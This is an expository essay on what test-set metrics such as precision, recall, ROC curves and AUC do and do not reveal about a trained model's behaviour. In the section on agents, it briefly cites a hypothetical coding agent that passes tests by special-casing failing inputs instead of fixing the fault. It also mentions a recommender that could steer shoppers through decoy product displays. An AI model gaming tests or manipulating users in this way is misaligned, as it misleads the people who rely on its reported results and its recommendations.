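# Can test-set metrics fully describe what a trained model does?

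## What do test-set metrics record, and what is a model's behaviour?

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. A spam filter, for example, sorts messages into spam and ordinary mail. An algorithm produces the classifier from examples already labelled with the correct class. Developers usually summarise the finished model with test-set metrics, which they compute by running it on labelled examples kept out of training. The best known are precision, recall and the ROC curve. Some researchers hold that these metrics fully describe what a simple model does, but not what a complex one does. Whether they are right depends on what the metrics record and what a full description would have to contain.

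In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) describes the whole field as depending on "one simple trick", the split between training data and test data. The split became the norm partly through DARPA, the research arm of the US defence department. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, DARPA had spent years funding grand promises about machine intelligence and could not tell whether anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s it adopted the Common Task Framework, under which researchers worked on narrow learning problems with public data and the agency scored them on data they had not seen.

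### Scores, thresholds and the confusion matrix

A trained model f takes an input x, such as a patient's laboratory results. Most classifiers that choose between two classes, positive and negative, compute a score f(x), often between 0 and 1, that is higher the more x resembles the positive class. The classifier answers "positive" when f(x) is above a threshold t and "negative" otherwise. Once training stops, f is a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) calls such a model deterministic, meaning that identical inputs always produce the same response.

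The test set consists of inputs with their correct labels, and the source from which they come is the test distribution. Take a test set of 100 cases, 50 of them positive. The model answers "positive" for 45 of the 50 positives and, wrongly, for 5 of the 50 negatives. The four resulting counts make up the confusion matrix:

| | Model answers "positive" | Model answers "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 45 true positives (TP) | 5 false negatives (FN) |
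| Truly negative | 5 false positives (FP) | 45 true negatives (TN) |

The common metrics are ratios of these counts:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 45/50 = 0.90
- Recall, or the true-positive rate = TP / (TP + FN) = 45/50 = 0.90
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN) = 5/50 = 0.10
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all cases = 90/100 = 0.90

*Precision, recall, F1* (Cafiero, 2026) defines precision and recall in terms of search. Precision is the share of retrieved items that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant items that the search retrieved.

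Precision, recall and accuracy are equal here only because the example is symmetrical. They differ widely when one class is rare. *Evaluating Classification Models* (Sun, 2026) works through 59,054 card transactions, of which 2,119 were fraudulent, using a model that classifies each transaction by a vote among the five most similar ones. The model's accuracy was 97.2%, but calling every transaction normal would score 96.4%. The model caught 595 of the frauds, a recall of 28.1%, and raised 118 false alarms, for a precision of 83.5%. Sun computed these figures on the training data, as an exercise in the formulas, so the model would probably do worse on new transactions.

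That caveat matters because the counts interest people mainly as an estimate of something else. Freiesleben and Zezulka state the inference exactly. Let ℓ be a penalty for a wrong answer, for instance 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The empirical error is the average penalty over the n test cases,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

and the expected error is R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average one would find with an unlimited supply of cases from the same distribution. The first is a sound estimate of the second if the test data are independent of the model, if the cases are independent draws from one distribution, and if there are enough of them. Weaker versions of these conditions will sometimes do, at the price of wider error bounds.

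*Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) restates the standard result for how many cases are needed to estimate a score that is computed for each case and then averaged. With probability at least 1 − δ, an estimate from m fresh cases is within α of the true average if m ≥ τ·ln(1/δ)/α², where τ is a fixed constant. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many cases. In the 100-case example, the accuracy of 0.90 has a standard error of 0.03, so the long-run figure is probably between 0.84 and 0.96. Recall is even less certain because it is computed from only the 50 positives.

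Talwar's formula does not depend on the size or kind of the model, so a hundred fresh test cases give the same guarantee about the average accuracy of an enormous neural network as about that of a three-line rule. If metrics describe simple models well and complex ones badly, the reason cannot be that averages are harder to estimate for complex models. But Talwar also proves that when the test cases may have been in the training data, the model's outputs on them support an accurate estimate only if a few inputs account for nearly all the probability, as the most common questions to a transit agency's chatbot might.

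### The ROC curve

The confusion matrix above is for one threshold. Suppose the model assigns only four different scores to the same 100 cases, distributed as follows, and we lower the threshold past each score in turn.

| Score | Positives with this score | Negatives with this score | Recall, threshold just below | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
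| 0.7 | 15 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 35 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A threshold of 0.5 gives the row for 0.7, the confusion matrix already worked out. A hospital that is especially worried about missed cases might prefer the next row down, which has three more true positives and ten more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every threshold, from (0, 0), where no cases pass, to (1, 1), where all of them do. Some texts, including *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), plot the true-negative rate instead of the false-positive rate, which gives the mirror image. In *ROC Analysis*, Flach (2016) describes an equivalent construction for test cases whose scores all differ, which sorts the cases from highest score to lowest, then steps up for each positive and right for each negative.

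The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. This is because recall, with the threshold set at a negative case's score, is the share of positives that score higher, and averaging that recall over all the negatives gives the area. The example has 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of a positive and a negative. Counting ties as half, 2,345 of them are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.938. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) proves the equality for continuous scores, and *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) checks it numerically on a classifier of stars, where both calculations give 0.9858. An AUC of 1 means that every positive outscores every negative, an AUC of 0 means the reverse, and a model that gives every case the same score has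 an AUC of 0.5.

### Behaviour and repertoire

Each of these metrics compares outputs with correct labels. A model also does things that nobody marks right or wrong. For example, a credit model might lower the score of everyone who leaves the telephone field blank, whether or not they repaid. A behaviour is any such regularity in how a model's outputs depend on its inputs, even if nobody scores it. The model's behavioural repertoire is everything it would output over all the inputs it can accept.

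*Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2023) defines behaviour formally. It treats a generative model as a function M from an input and a source of randomness to an output. A behaviour is a function B from the same inputs to some feature of the output. For an image generator, B might map each prompt to the probability that the picture contains at least one dog. For a language model, B might predict whether the text will end up repeating itself in a loop. A behaviour therefore partly predicts the model's output, and the paper measures its usefulness by the mutual information between B(X) and that output, which is the number of bits by which knowing B(X) reduces uncertainty about the output.

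The number of bits depends on which inputs are counted. They could be the inputs that people actually supply, or the probability could be spread evenly over everything the model accepts, which Holtzman and colleagues call the "mechanistic distribution". Explaining a language model under that distribution would require predicting features of its replies to long strings of gibberish. The two choices differ vastly even for a small task. The MNIST benchmark asks for the digit in a handwritten image of 28 by 28 pixels, each with 256 possible shades of grey. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ such images, and the test set holds 10,000, on which the best methods reach about 99.87% accuracy. Nearly all the other images look like static and have no correct label, so accuracy is not defined for them, yet a classifier built to pick one of ten digits will still pick one. The claim that metrics fully describe a model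 is therefore far easier to defend for the inputs of daily use than for everything the model accepts.

*BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining agents that learn by trial and error, defines behaviour more narrowly. It builds on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle and counts something as a behaviour only if it consists of actions, recurs across episodes, comes in degrees and has a limited scope. Its example is a warehouse robot that speeds up as it approaches human workers. By this definition, a single odd answer to a single odd input is not a behaviour. But it is still part of the model's repertoire, and sometimes it is what people want to know about, as with a fault in a medical device.

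### When a metric identifies a property

*Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) defines when a metric identifies a property of a model. Let Π be a set of models (agents' policies in the paper), M a metric and φ the property. M identifies φ if Π contains no two models A and B with M(A) = M(B) but φ(A) ≠ φ(B). Anyone who knows a model's metric value could then, in principle, work out the property.

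The four counts in a confusion matrix determine precision, so two models with the same counts must have the same precision. Recall alone does not determine it. A model with 45 true positives and 20 false positives also has a recall of 0.90, but its precision is 0.69. Cherep and colleagues consider larger differences. In one of their scenarios, two coding agents each repair a program so that it passes every test, but one writes special cases for the inputs that used to fail, while the other fixes the underlying fault. Both agents get the same score, even though their code differs in robustness.

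A set of metrics exhausts a model's repertoire if it determines every property of the model's behaviour. The output on each input is one such property, so metrics exhaust the repertoire only when any two candidate models with the same scores also give the same output on every input. Whether this holds depends heavily on Π, the set of candidate models. If Π contains only two known models with different recall, then recall identifies the model and therefore all its outputs. But if Π contains every possible function on a large space of inputs, a score from a hundred cases leaves most outputs undetermined. A claim that metrics exhaust a simple model's repertoire is therefore partly a claim about how much was known about the model before seeing its scores.

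### Performance, outputs and rules

Three questions about a model are easy to confuse: how well it does on average over the test distribution, what it outputs on every input, and whether a person can state the rule behind the outputs. Answering one often leaves the others open. A lender's rule that refuses every applicant under 25 is easy to state and apply to any applicant, but nobody can know its accuracy without records of who repaid. In a table with a million rows and an arbitrary answer in each, any output is easy to look up, but there may be no rule to state that is shorter than the table. If a neural network has an accuracy of 0.90 on fresh cases, we know its average performance to within a few points, but not what it outputs on every input or whether a person could state the rule behind those outputs.

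*Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) uses the same contrast when it describes a machine-learning model as a set of compact rules, a more efficient description than a list of all the inputs and their labels. For Holtzman and colleagues, the most informative behaviour of a deterministic model is the model itself, which predicts every output but explains nothing. They therefore look for a behaviour B that minimises the length of B's description plus a weighted term for the uncertainty about the output that remains once B is known. On this view, a statable rule is short and leaves little uncertainty about the output.

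People ask these questions about quite different kinds of model. A decision tree is a flowchart in which each step compares a feature of the input with a fixed value and each path ends in a score. Naive Bayes combines the evidence each feature gives for a class as if the features were independent. Kernel methods, of which the support vector machine is the best known, score a new input by its weighted similarity to stored training examples. A neural network passes the input through layers of simple units whose connection strengths are set by training. A shallow network has one or two layers between input and output, and a deep network has many.

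Language models are deep networks that continue a text one fragment at a time and accept almost any string as input. An agent is a language model with access to tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Cherep and colleagues contrast agents with static systems such as spam filters and credit-risk models, which map an input to an output in one step and usually keep no memory of it. An agent acts, observes the result and acts again, so its input includes the consequences of its earlier actions.

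## Why would anyone say that metrics fully describe a simple model?

The claim that metrics cannot fully describe complex AI systems comes largely from researchers at the MIT Media Lab, who wanted social scientists to study machines. Their work does not imply that metrics fully describe simple models. That claim is harder to trace and needs a separate argument.

### The machine-behaviour programme

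Epstein, Payne and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the AI Knowledge Gap*, argued that computer scientists build AI systems much faster than anyone studies how those systems behave. They were writing about systems already in use, such as those that help decide who gets a loan or when to shorten a prisoner's sentence. They wrote that ROC curves and other engineering tools are "not capable of fully explaining these systems and their behavior".

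They class the ROC curve as an engineering tool because researchers mostly use it to check whether a new system beats an old one. AI conferences commonly reject papers that offer no technical advance, so researchers tend to ask questions that help them build better systems, and a score is often enough to answer those questions.

Epstein and colleagues wanted experiments instead, in which researchers give an AI system controlled inputs, vary one thing at a time and measure how the outputs change. In one study they cite, Hannak and colleagues varied customers' web browsers, operating systems and browsing histories to see whether online shops' pricing algorithms treated them differently. An ROC curve could not have shown this because it requires a correct answer for every case, and there is no correct price for a customer with a particular browser.

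Another of their examples is closer to ordinary testing. Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial face-recognition systems got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Anyone with labelled photographs can compute this difference in error rates. The overall error rate hid it only because it averaged over both groups.

Quanta Magazine (2019) traces the wider programme to a conversation between Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian in October 2017. They called the field "machine behaviour", and *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) set out its agenda. The field is modelled on ethology, the study of animal behaviour, which examines both an animal's physiology and its environment. Ethologists follow Nikolaas Tinbergen in asking what a behaviour is for, what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual and how it evolved.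 A benchmark score covers none of this. Rahwan and colleagues accept that scores have helped engineers build faster and more accurate systems, but they want broader measurements, including how algorithms act in new environments and how people change in response.

David Parkes, a co-author, gave an example in Harvard Gazette's *The science of the artificial* (2019). Shoppers who see a cheap, a moderate and an expensive coffee machine tend to pick the moderate one. Shown a moderate, an expensive and a luxury machine, they tend to pick the expensive one. A recommendation algorithm could learn to raise revenue by choosing what to display alongside each product. No one could tell from its sales figures alone whether it was doing this or had become better at finding what people want.

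The group also designed a website, TuringBox, where programmers would upload algorithms and other researchers would experiment on them. The name refers to the boxes in which researchers of the 1930s studied animals under controlled conditions. As the group described it, an experimenter would select a stimulus, a few AI systems and a metric, and the site would return the outputs measured against that metric. So the group did not object to metrics as such, but wanted researchers to choose the inputs and decide what to measure. Each experiment would then be a stress test, meaning a test on inputs chosen to probe one behaviour rather than drawn at random from the test distribution. The site was not yet working when its designers wrote its questions-and-answers page, and the MIT Media Lab now lists the project as archived.

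### What the group wrote about simple algorithms

The TuringBox questions-and-answers page explains what machine behaviour is, what a "box" is, when the site would open and where the name comes from. It does not contrast decision trees or Naive Bayes with deep networks. Epstein and colleagues write that complex models make it hard to predict a system's behaviour from its structure, but they name no family of simple models for which it would be easy. They also do not claim that ROC curves fully explain any model.

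In an earlier *Nautilus* essay, *Machine Behavior Needs to Be an Academic Discipline*, Rahwan and Cebrian single out deep networks because people cannot easily interpret the networks' internal states. But they also give two reasons for studying behaviour that apply to algorithms of any size, even a ten-line program. Companies keep many algorithms secret, so outsiders can see only inputs and outputs. And some behaviour appears only when an algorithm interacts with others, as when trading programs react to one another in a market.

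In *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan and colleagues use "AI agents" for both complex and simple algorithms, and they argue that the variety and number of algorithms in use would make their behaviour hard to study even if each were relatively simple. Parkes comes closest to the missing contrast when he points out that the code for training a deep network may take only tens of lines, while the trained model is "somewhat inscrutable". He mentions requiring simpler models as one possible remedy, but his point is that people can understand them more easily, not that precision or recall would fully describe them.

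The argument that metrics suffice for simple models is therefore a reconstruction of what someone would have to believe to accept the group's complaint about complex systems but think it doesn't apply to simple ones.

### The argument in four premises

1. A simple model has few distinct behaviours.
2. A test set visits all of them.
3. The metrics record what the test set finds.
4. As models become more complex, premises 1 and 2 stop being true.

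If all four hold, metrics exhaust the repertoire of a simple model but not that of a complex one.

A small decision tree shows why the first two premises are attractive. A tree with three yes-or-no questions along each path has at most eight paths, and every input that follows the same path gets the same score. If each path receives at least 1% of the cases in the test distribution, the chance that a test set of 1,000 cases misses a particular path is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, and the chance that it misses at least one of the eight is below 1 in 2,800. A tree with twenty questions along each path can have 2²⁰ paths, more than a million, and the same test set would reach fewer than one in a thousand of them.

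Premise 3 is the only premise that does not depend on the model's complexity. The confusion matrix for the eight-path tree adds up the results from all eight paths, so it does not show which path produced which errors. If losing that information matters, it matters as much for the smallest tree as for a language model.

The word "simple" is also ambiguous, because a model can be small in one respect and large in another. A Naive Bayes classifier with two classes and 30 yes-or-no features needs only 61 numbers, one for how common the positive class is and two for each feature. But it assigns a class to every combination of those features, and there are 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. Premise 1 will seem plausible to someone who judges the model's size by its 61 numbers, but not to someone who judges it by how many inputs are possible.

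Small models are also not always easy to read. *Applications of Psychological Science for Actionable Analytics* (2018), a paper on models that predict software defects, reports that users struggle to work out from a Naive Bayes classifier's frequency tables which small changes to a project would most affect its risk of defects. Decision trees that run to many pages are also hard to follow. These observations come from the authors' experience and earlier work in one field, but they count against the assumption that anyone who can inspect a "simple" model knows what it does.

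People who know what a small model does have usually learned it from the model, not from its scores. *AI Evaluation* (2014) explains that evaluators can work out how a simple enough program will perform from its algorithm, which is called white-box assessment. This becomes difficult or impossible as systems grow more sophisticated, so evaluators treat them as black boxes and measure their average performance on a set of problems. On this account, evaluators fall back on test scores when they can no longer analyse the system. This may explain much of the argument's appeal. Someone who has read an eight-path tree and seen its accuracy knows everything it will output, and can easily attribute that knowledge to the accuracy figure when it came from reading the tree.

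The premises come under strain at different points as models change:

| Kind of model | Premises under strain | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small decision tree | 3 | A test set can reach every path, but the metrics add the paths together. |
| Large decision tree | 1 and 2 | There may be more paths than test cases. |
| Naive Bayes | 2 | A few numbers fix the answers to far more combinations of features than any test set contains. |
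| Kernel methods | 1 | The score often changes gradually with similarity to many stored examples, so there are no separate paths to count. |
| Shallow networks | 1 | The units act in combination, and the number of combinations can grow much faster than the number of units. |
| Deep networks | 2 | All the test cases may contain the same shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the test data but is not what the task is about. |
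| Language models | 1, 2 and 3 | They accept almost any text and can answer in many ways, and a score usually covers one aspect of the answer. |
| Agents | 2 and 3 | Each action changes the next input, and a record of success leaves out the steps that led to it. |

The decline from simple models to complex ones looks less steady in the table than premise 4 suggests. Premise 2 is already hard to maintain for naive Bayes, and premise 3 is doubtful from the first row.

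### Drawing the line at agents

Cherep and colleagues distinguish static systems from agents. They describe a static system as one that gives an answer, which a person interprets before deciding what to do. Evaluators of such systems therefore focus on how often the answers are right and what kinds of error occur. An agent makes the decisions itself, and they argue that nobody can predict all of its behaviour from its design.

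This distinction is separate from the one based on complexity. Cherep and colleagues count both image classifiers and spam filters as static. A deep network that recognises faces therefore belongs in the same category as a Naive Bayes spam filter, even though the network may have thousands of times as many adjustable numbers.

Cherep and colleagues illustrate what they think metrics miss with a scenario in which two customer-service agents both earn a "satisfied" rating. One asks questions about the complaint and works towards a solution, while the other immediately offers a full refund, which may encourage customers to complain opportunistically. To tell the agents apart, they suggest measuring how the length of the conversation varies with the difficulty of the complaint. An agent that handles every complaint the same way is probably following a script.

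The scenario is invented, but they also cite an experiment with real controllers. Raffin and colleagues (2023) tested two kinds of controller on simulated walking robots. One was a deep network that had learned by trial and error, and the other was a minimal oscillator that repeats a rhythm and ignores the sensors. The simple controller and the complex one had comparable scores on the usual benchmarks, but when the researchers added noise to the sensors, the networks' performance fell sharply while the oscillators kept working. Which controller depended on its sensors could not be told from the benchmark scores.

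Cherep and colleagues reject the idea that a longer list of metrics could solve the problem, because two agents can match on every metric in the list and still differ in strategy. Someone also has to notice a behaviour before they can write a metric for it. A longer list therefore can't guarantee a complete description, but adding metrics may still be good practical advice, because each well-chosen one rules out some agents that the others could not separate.

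Their division between static models and agents is also less sharp than it seems. They concede that a single score is an unreliable summary even of static models, citing Ribeiro and colleagues (2020), who found systematic failures in language software that its overall accuracy had concealed. So metrics may not fully describe a static model either. The case for treating agents separately is that their tasks and possible actions are broader and less well specified, and that tests of their behaviour are less developed.

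### Holtzman's bicycle

Holtzman and colleagues argue that benchmark scores do not fully describe a model's behaviour, even when the benchmarks are valid. They imagine the "Newformer", a language model with an entirely new internal design that beats existing models on most benchmarks, with results that other laboratories confirm. Researchers would then know that the Newformer is better at what they wanted it to do, but not what it does differently from existing models.

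Holtzman and colleagues argue that benchmarks cannot be used to discover behaviour that nobody has yet observed. If the Newformer did well on one task and badly on a closely related one, the gap would suggest where to look, but a person would still have to read the outputs and form a hypothesis. For example, researchers reading the outputs of the language model GPT-2 noticed that particular phrases could prompt it to write summaries, and only afterwards tested this on benchmarks.

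Scores are also not detailed enough to characterise behaviour that people already know about. For example, a good summary of a news article has to repeat names that may not have appeared in the model's training data, so the model must be able to copy from its input. A summarisation score measures the quality of the summaries but does not directly show whether or when the model copies.

Holtzman and colleagues compare this to performance data about a bicycle, which would not be enough to reconstruct its gears. Two bicycles could complete a flat course in the same time and climb the same hill in the same time, even if one had three gears and the other eleven. However many accurate timings a rider had, they would still have to shift down or look at the gears to find out what shifting down does.

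The bicycle comparison is a problem for the view that metrics fully describe only simple models, because a bicycle is a simple machine. Its gears are easy to understand because people can see them, not because anyone has timed the bicycle. Likewise, people understand a small decision tree by reading it, not from its metrics.

Outputs can reveal a great deal about a machine when each one is paired with the input that produced it. For example, a cyclist who recorded how fast the pedals and wheels turned at every moment could calculate the gear ratios without looking at the bicycle, because each ratio is the number of wheel turns per turn of the pedals. However, a precision or recall figure no longer contains the individual pairs of inputs and outputs.

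## What does a metric leave out, whatever the model?

A precision or recall figure leaves out the same amount for a decision tree as for a deep network, because the amount depends on the arithmetic used to calculate the figure.

### How many answers fit one confusion matrix

In the 100-case example, the model caught 45 of the 50 positives and raised 5 false alarms among the 50 negatives. The confusion matrix gives these counts but does not show which cases the model got wrong. There are C(50,5) = 2,118,760 possible sets of 5 missed positives, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the same number of possible sets of 5 false alarms. So about 4.5 trillion different patterns of answers produce the same confusion matrix, and therefore the same precision, recall and accuracy. If only the accuracy of 0.90 is known, there are C(100,10) possible patterns, or about 17 trillion.

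Many models could not produce all of these patterns. A decision tree with eight known paths can give at most 2⁸ = 256 patterns of yes-or-no answers. But we can rule out the other patterns because we know the paths, and the confusion matrix rules out only what it would for any model.

Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, studied what this means for people whom a model classifies. A problem shows predictive multiplicity if models that score about equally well give different answers on individual cases. Their smallest example has 100 cases with two yes-or-no features, and four linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold:

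| Features | Cases | Model a | Model b | Model c | Model d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 25 negative | − | − | − | + |
| (0, 1) | 25 positive | + | + | − | + |
| (1, 0) | 25 positive | + | − | + | + |
| (1, 1) | 25 negative | + | − | − | − |

Each model gets 75 cases right, the most any linear classifier can get right here, and any two of them disagree on 50 cases. Models a and d even have the same confusion matrix, with 50 true positives and 25 false positives, but disagree on every negative case.

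Marx and colleagues measure multiplicity in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of cases that at least one competing model would answer differently from the model in use. Discrepancy is the largest share of answers that would change if the developer switched to one of the competing models. In the example, ambiguity is 100% and discrepancy is 50%. Marx and colleagues compute both measures on the training data, but the definitions apply to any labelled cases.

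They also prove that discrepancy is at most twice the error rate of the model in use, plus whatever extra error the developer would tolerate in a competitor. When there are only two possible answers, exactly one model is wrong wherever two models disagree, so their disagreements cannot outnumber their combined errors. If each model makes 10 errors on the 100 cases, they can disagree on at most 20. If both have perfect scores, they must agree on every test case, but they may still disagree on inputs outside the test set.

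The same problem affects models that output probabilities. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) shows that models that perform almost equally well overall can assign the same person substantially different risks.

### What the order of the scores leaves out

A ROC curve covers every threshold, so it contains more information than one confusion matrix, but it depends only on the order of the scores. If we apply a strictly increasing function to the scores, their order stays the same and no two different scores become equal. Each threshold on the old scores then has a matching threshold on the new ones that passes exactly the same cases, so the curve does not change. *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms* (2018) gives this proof and extends it to the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall.

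In the 100-case example, the model used four scores. We can replace them with four much higher ones in the same order:

| Original score | New score | Cases with this score | Share that are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 31 | 0.97 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 19 | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 0.97 | 13 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 37 | 0.05 |

The AUC is 0.938 for both sets of scores, but anyone who read the new scores as probabilities would think all 100 cases were almost certainly positive.

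A model is calibrated if, among the cases that receive a score of s, a proportion s are positive. The original scores are roughly calibrated, but the new ones are not. Calibration matters when people use the scores to make decisions. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains that the best threshold for a calibrated model follows directly from how harmful each kind of error is. If missing a sick patient does four times as much harm as treating a healthy one, a hospital should treat everyone whose risk is above 0.2. It would treat 63 of the 100 patients if it used the original scores and all 100 if it used the new ones.

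Other test-set metrics depend on calibration. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting a positive as 1 and a negative as 0, so lower is better. It is 0.091 for the original scores and 0.465 for the new ones. A model that gave every case a score of 0.5 would get 0.25. The lack of calibration information is therefore a limitation of the ROC curve, and a developer can fill that gap by reporting a second number.

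Few developers do. Flores and colleagues used a language model to classify the metrics in 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common metric at two of the conferences, where more than half the papers used it, and AUC was the most common at the third, which specialises in health. The Brier score appeared in fewer than 15% of papers.

Adding the Brier score would still not show which cases the model gets wrong. If all 100 scores differ, the ROC curve depends only on the order of positives and negatives when the cases are ranked by score. Rearranging the 50 positives among themselves, or the 50 negatives among themselves, doesn't change that order, so 50! × 50! orderings of the cases, or about 10¹²⁹, give the same curve. They also give the same Brier score if the list of scores stays the same.

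### Hand's objection to the area under the curve

AUC reduces the whole curve to one number by averaging over thresholds, so it has to give each threshold some weight. In *Measuring classifier performance* (2009), the statistician David Hand objected to these weights. His argument starts from the costs of errors. If a hospital knows how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to raise a false alarm, it can choose the threshold that minimises its total loss. If it doesn't know, it can calculate this minimum loss for each plausible cost ratio and average the results, giving more weight to the likelier ratios.

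Hand proved that AUC amounts to an average of this kind, but with weights that come from the distribution of the model's scores. Two models with different scores therefore get different weights. Comparing them by AUC assumes that a missed cancer matters more under one model than under the other, although its seriousness doesn't depend on the model. Hand compared this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the heights. His proposed alternative, the H measure, uses the same distribution of costs for every model.

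If one model's ROC curve lies above the other's everywhere, that model ranks higher whatever the weights. But this is rare among models of similar quality. Hand cites a comparison by Provost and colleagues (1998) in which only one of ten datasets had a classifier that dominated all the others.

Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, gives a small example of AUC favouring the wrong model. A lender ranks ten applicants, five of whom would repay (R) and five of whom would default (D), from the most to the least creditworthy:

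- Model A: R D R R R D R D D D
- Model B: R R R D D D R D R D

Model A has an AUC of 0.80 and model B has 0.72. If the lender can fund only three loans, model A's top three applicants are two repayers and a defaulter, while model B's are all repayers. Model A's AUC is higher because it ranks applicants better further down the list, among those the lender will refuse anyway. Baranovski recommends comparing the models at the decision the lender will make, by subtracting the share of defaulters approved from the share of repayers approved. The result is 0.2 for model A and 0.6 for model B.

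Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) defend AUC in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. They point out that AUC is also the probability that a random positive outscores a random negative, which means the same thing for every model. Hand does not dispute this. Flach and colleagues also reject his assumption that users always find the best threshold. Suppose instead that a user sets the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen case, that all cost ratios are equally likely, and that the two classes are equally common. The expected loss is then (1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4 for every model, with no weights that differ between models. They add that the H measure's standard distribution of costs is as arbitrary as a uniform one.

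In *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) responded with a version of the objection that does not mention costs. Someone who plans to act on any probability above 0.9 should do so whichever model produced it, but AUC averages over thresholds that shift with the model. They accept that AUC is coherent for screening, such as when a fraud team can investigate only a fixed share of transactions. But AUC then treats every possible share as equally likely, which they think is almost never realistic.

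Setting the threshold at a random case's score is the same as acting on a random share of the cases. So the two sides largely agree on the mathematics and disagree about whether anyone uses classifiers this way. The lender with three loans does not use one this way. AUC is easier to defend when a developer must choose a model before knowing its thresholds. *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024) gives the example of developers who plan to set a separate threshold for each demographic group after training.

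A ROC curve shows how often sick and healthy patients test positive, but a doctor choosing a treatment wants to know how often patients who test positive are sick. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) makes the more sweeping claim that the rates on the curve are irrelevant to that choice. This goes too far, because a doctor who knows how common the disease is can calculate one from the other. But the curve doesn't show how common the disease is, and this makes a large difference to the precision. In the example, where half the cases were positive, a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.10 gave a precision of 0.90. If only 1% of 10,000 patients are sick, the same rates give 90 true positives and 990 false positives, so the precision is 0.08.

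### What averages hide

Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracy in each group, weighted by the group's share of the data. If a group makes up 2% of the data, a model can be wrong about every member of it and still be 98% accurate, provided it is right about everyone else. A model that makes the same number of mistakes, all outside the group, has the same overall accuracy.

Accuracy can also rise while a group's results get worse. Suppose a model classifies half of this group correctly and about 98% of everyone else, for an overall accuracy of 97%. An updated model that misclassifies the whole group but classifies everyone else correctly has an overall accuracy of 98%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would release the update.

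The remedy is to report accuracy by group, which would have exposed the face-recognition errors that Buolamwini and Gebru found, but someone has to think of the group first. Ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,024 combinations, and a test set of 1,000 cases cannot include them all, let alone measure accuracy within each. Comparing AUC between groups also runs into Hand's problem. Baranovski gives the example of a court that detains everyone with a risk score above 7, whatever their group. Each group's AUC instead gives most weight to the cutoffs where that group's scores lie.

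Averaging also gives every mistake the same weight, so accuracy is a sensible measure of loss only if a false alarm does as much harm as a miss. Flores and colleagues point out that in prostate cancer screening, a miss may lead to death, while a false alarm may lead to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Two models can have the same accuracy even if one mostly misses cancers and the other mostly raises false alarms.

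### How rarely must something happen to escape a test?

Even a metric that measures exactly the right thing is only an estimate from a limited number of cases. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth. If p is the true rate of some event, such as an error, and p̂ is its rate in n independent test cases, then

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

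To be 95% confident, we set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε. With 100 cases, ε is about 0.136, so a measured accuracy of 0.90 means the true accuracy is probably above 0.76. This bound is more cautious than the range of 0.84 to 0.96 from the standard error, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for every rate and sample size, while that range is approximate. With 10,000 cases, ε falls to about 0.014.

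A margin of 1.4 percentage points is good enough for comparing ordinary error rates, but it is of little use for rare events. A fault that occurs once in 5,000 uses has a rate of 0.02%, far smaller than the margin. If testers see no occurrences in n independent tests, the "rule of three" gives a much tighter limit, because they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. When the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no occurrences is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

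A behavior that never occurs in 10,000 tests could still have a true rate of nearly 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 10 million uses of the model would produce about 3,000 occurrences. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but testers cannot establish that from these tests. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 10 million, they would need about 30 million tests without an occurrence.

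The 10,000 tests also have to be independent. If testers write 100 questions and reword each one 100 times, they may learn little more than they would from 100 tests. They also have to look for the behaviour itself. If they only mark each answer right or wrong, the behaviour may well occur, but they won't count it unless it makes the answer wrong.

As with Talwar's formula, the size and design of the model make no difference to either limit.

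### Inputs from another source

Hoeffding's inequality and the rule of three assume that future cases come from the same source as the test cases, so they give no guarantee for inputs from other sources, however many tests the model passes.

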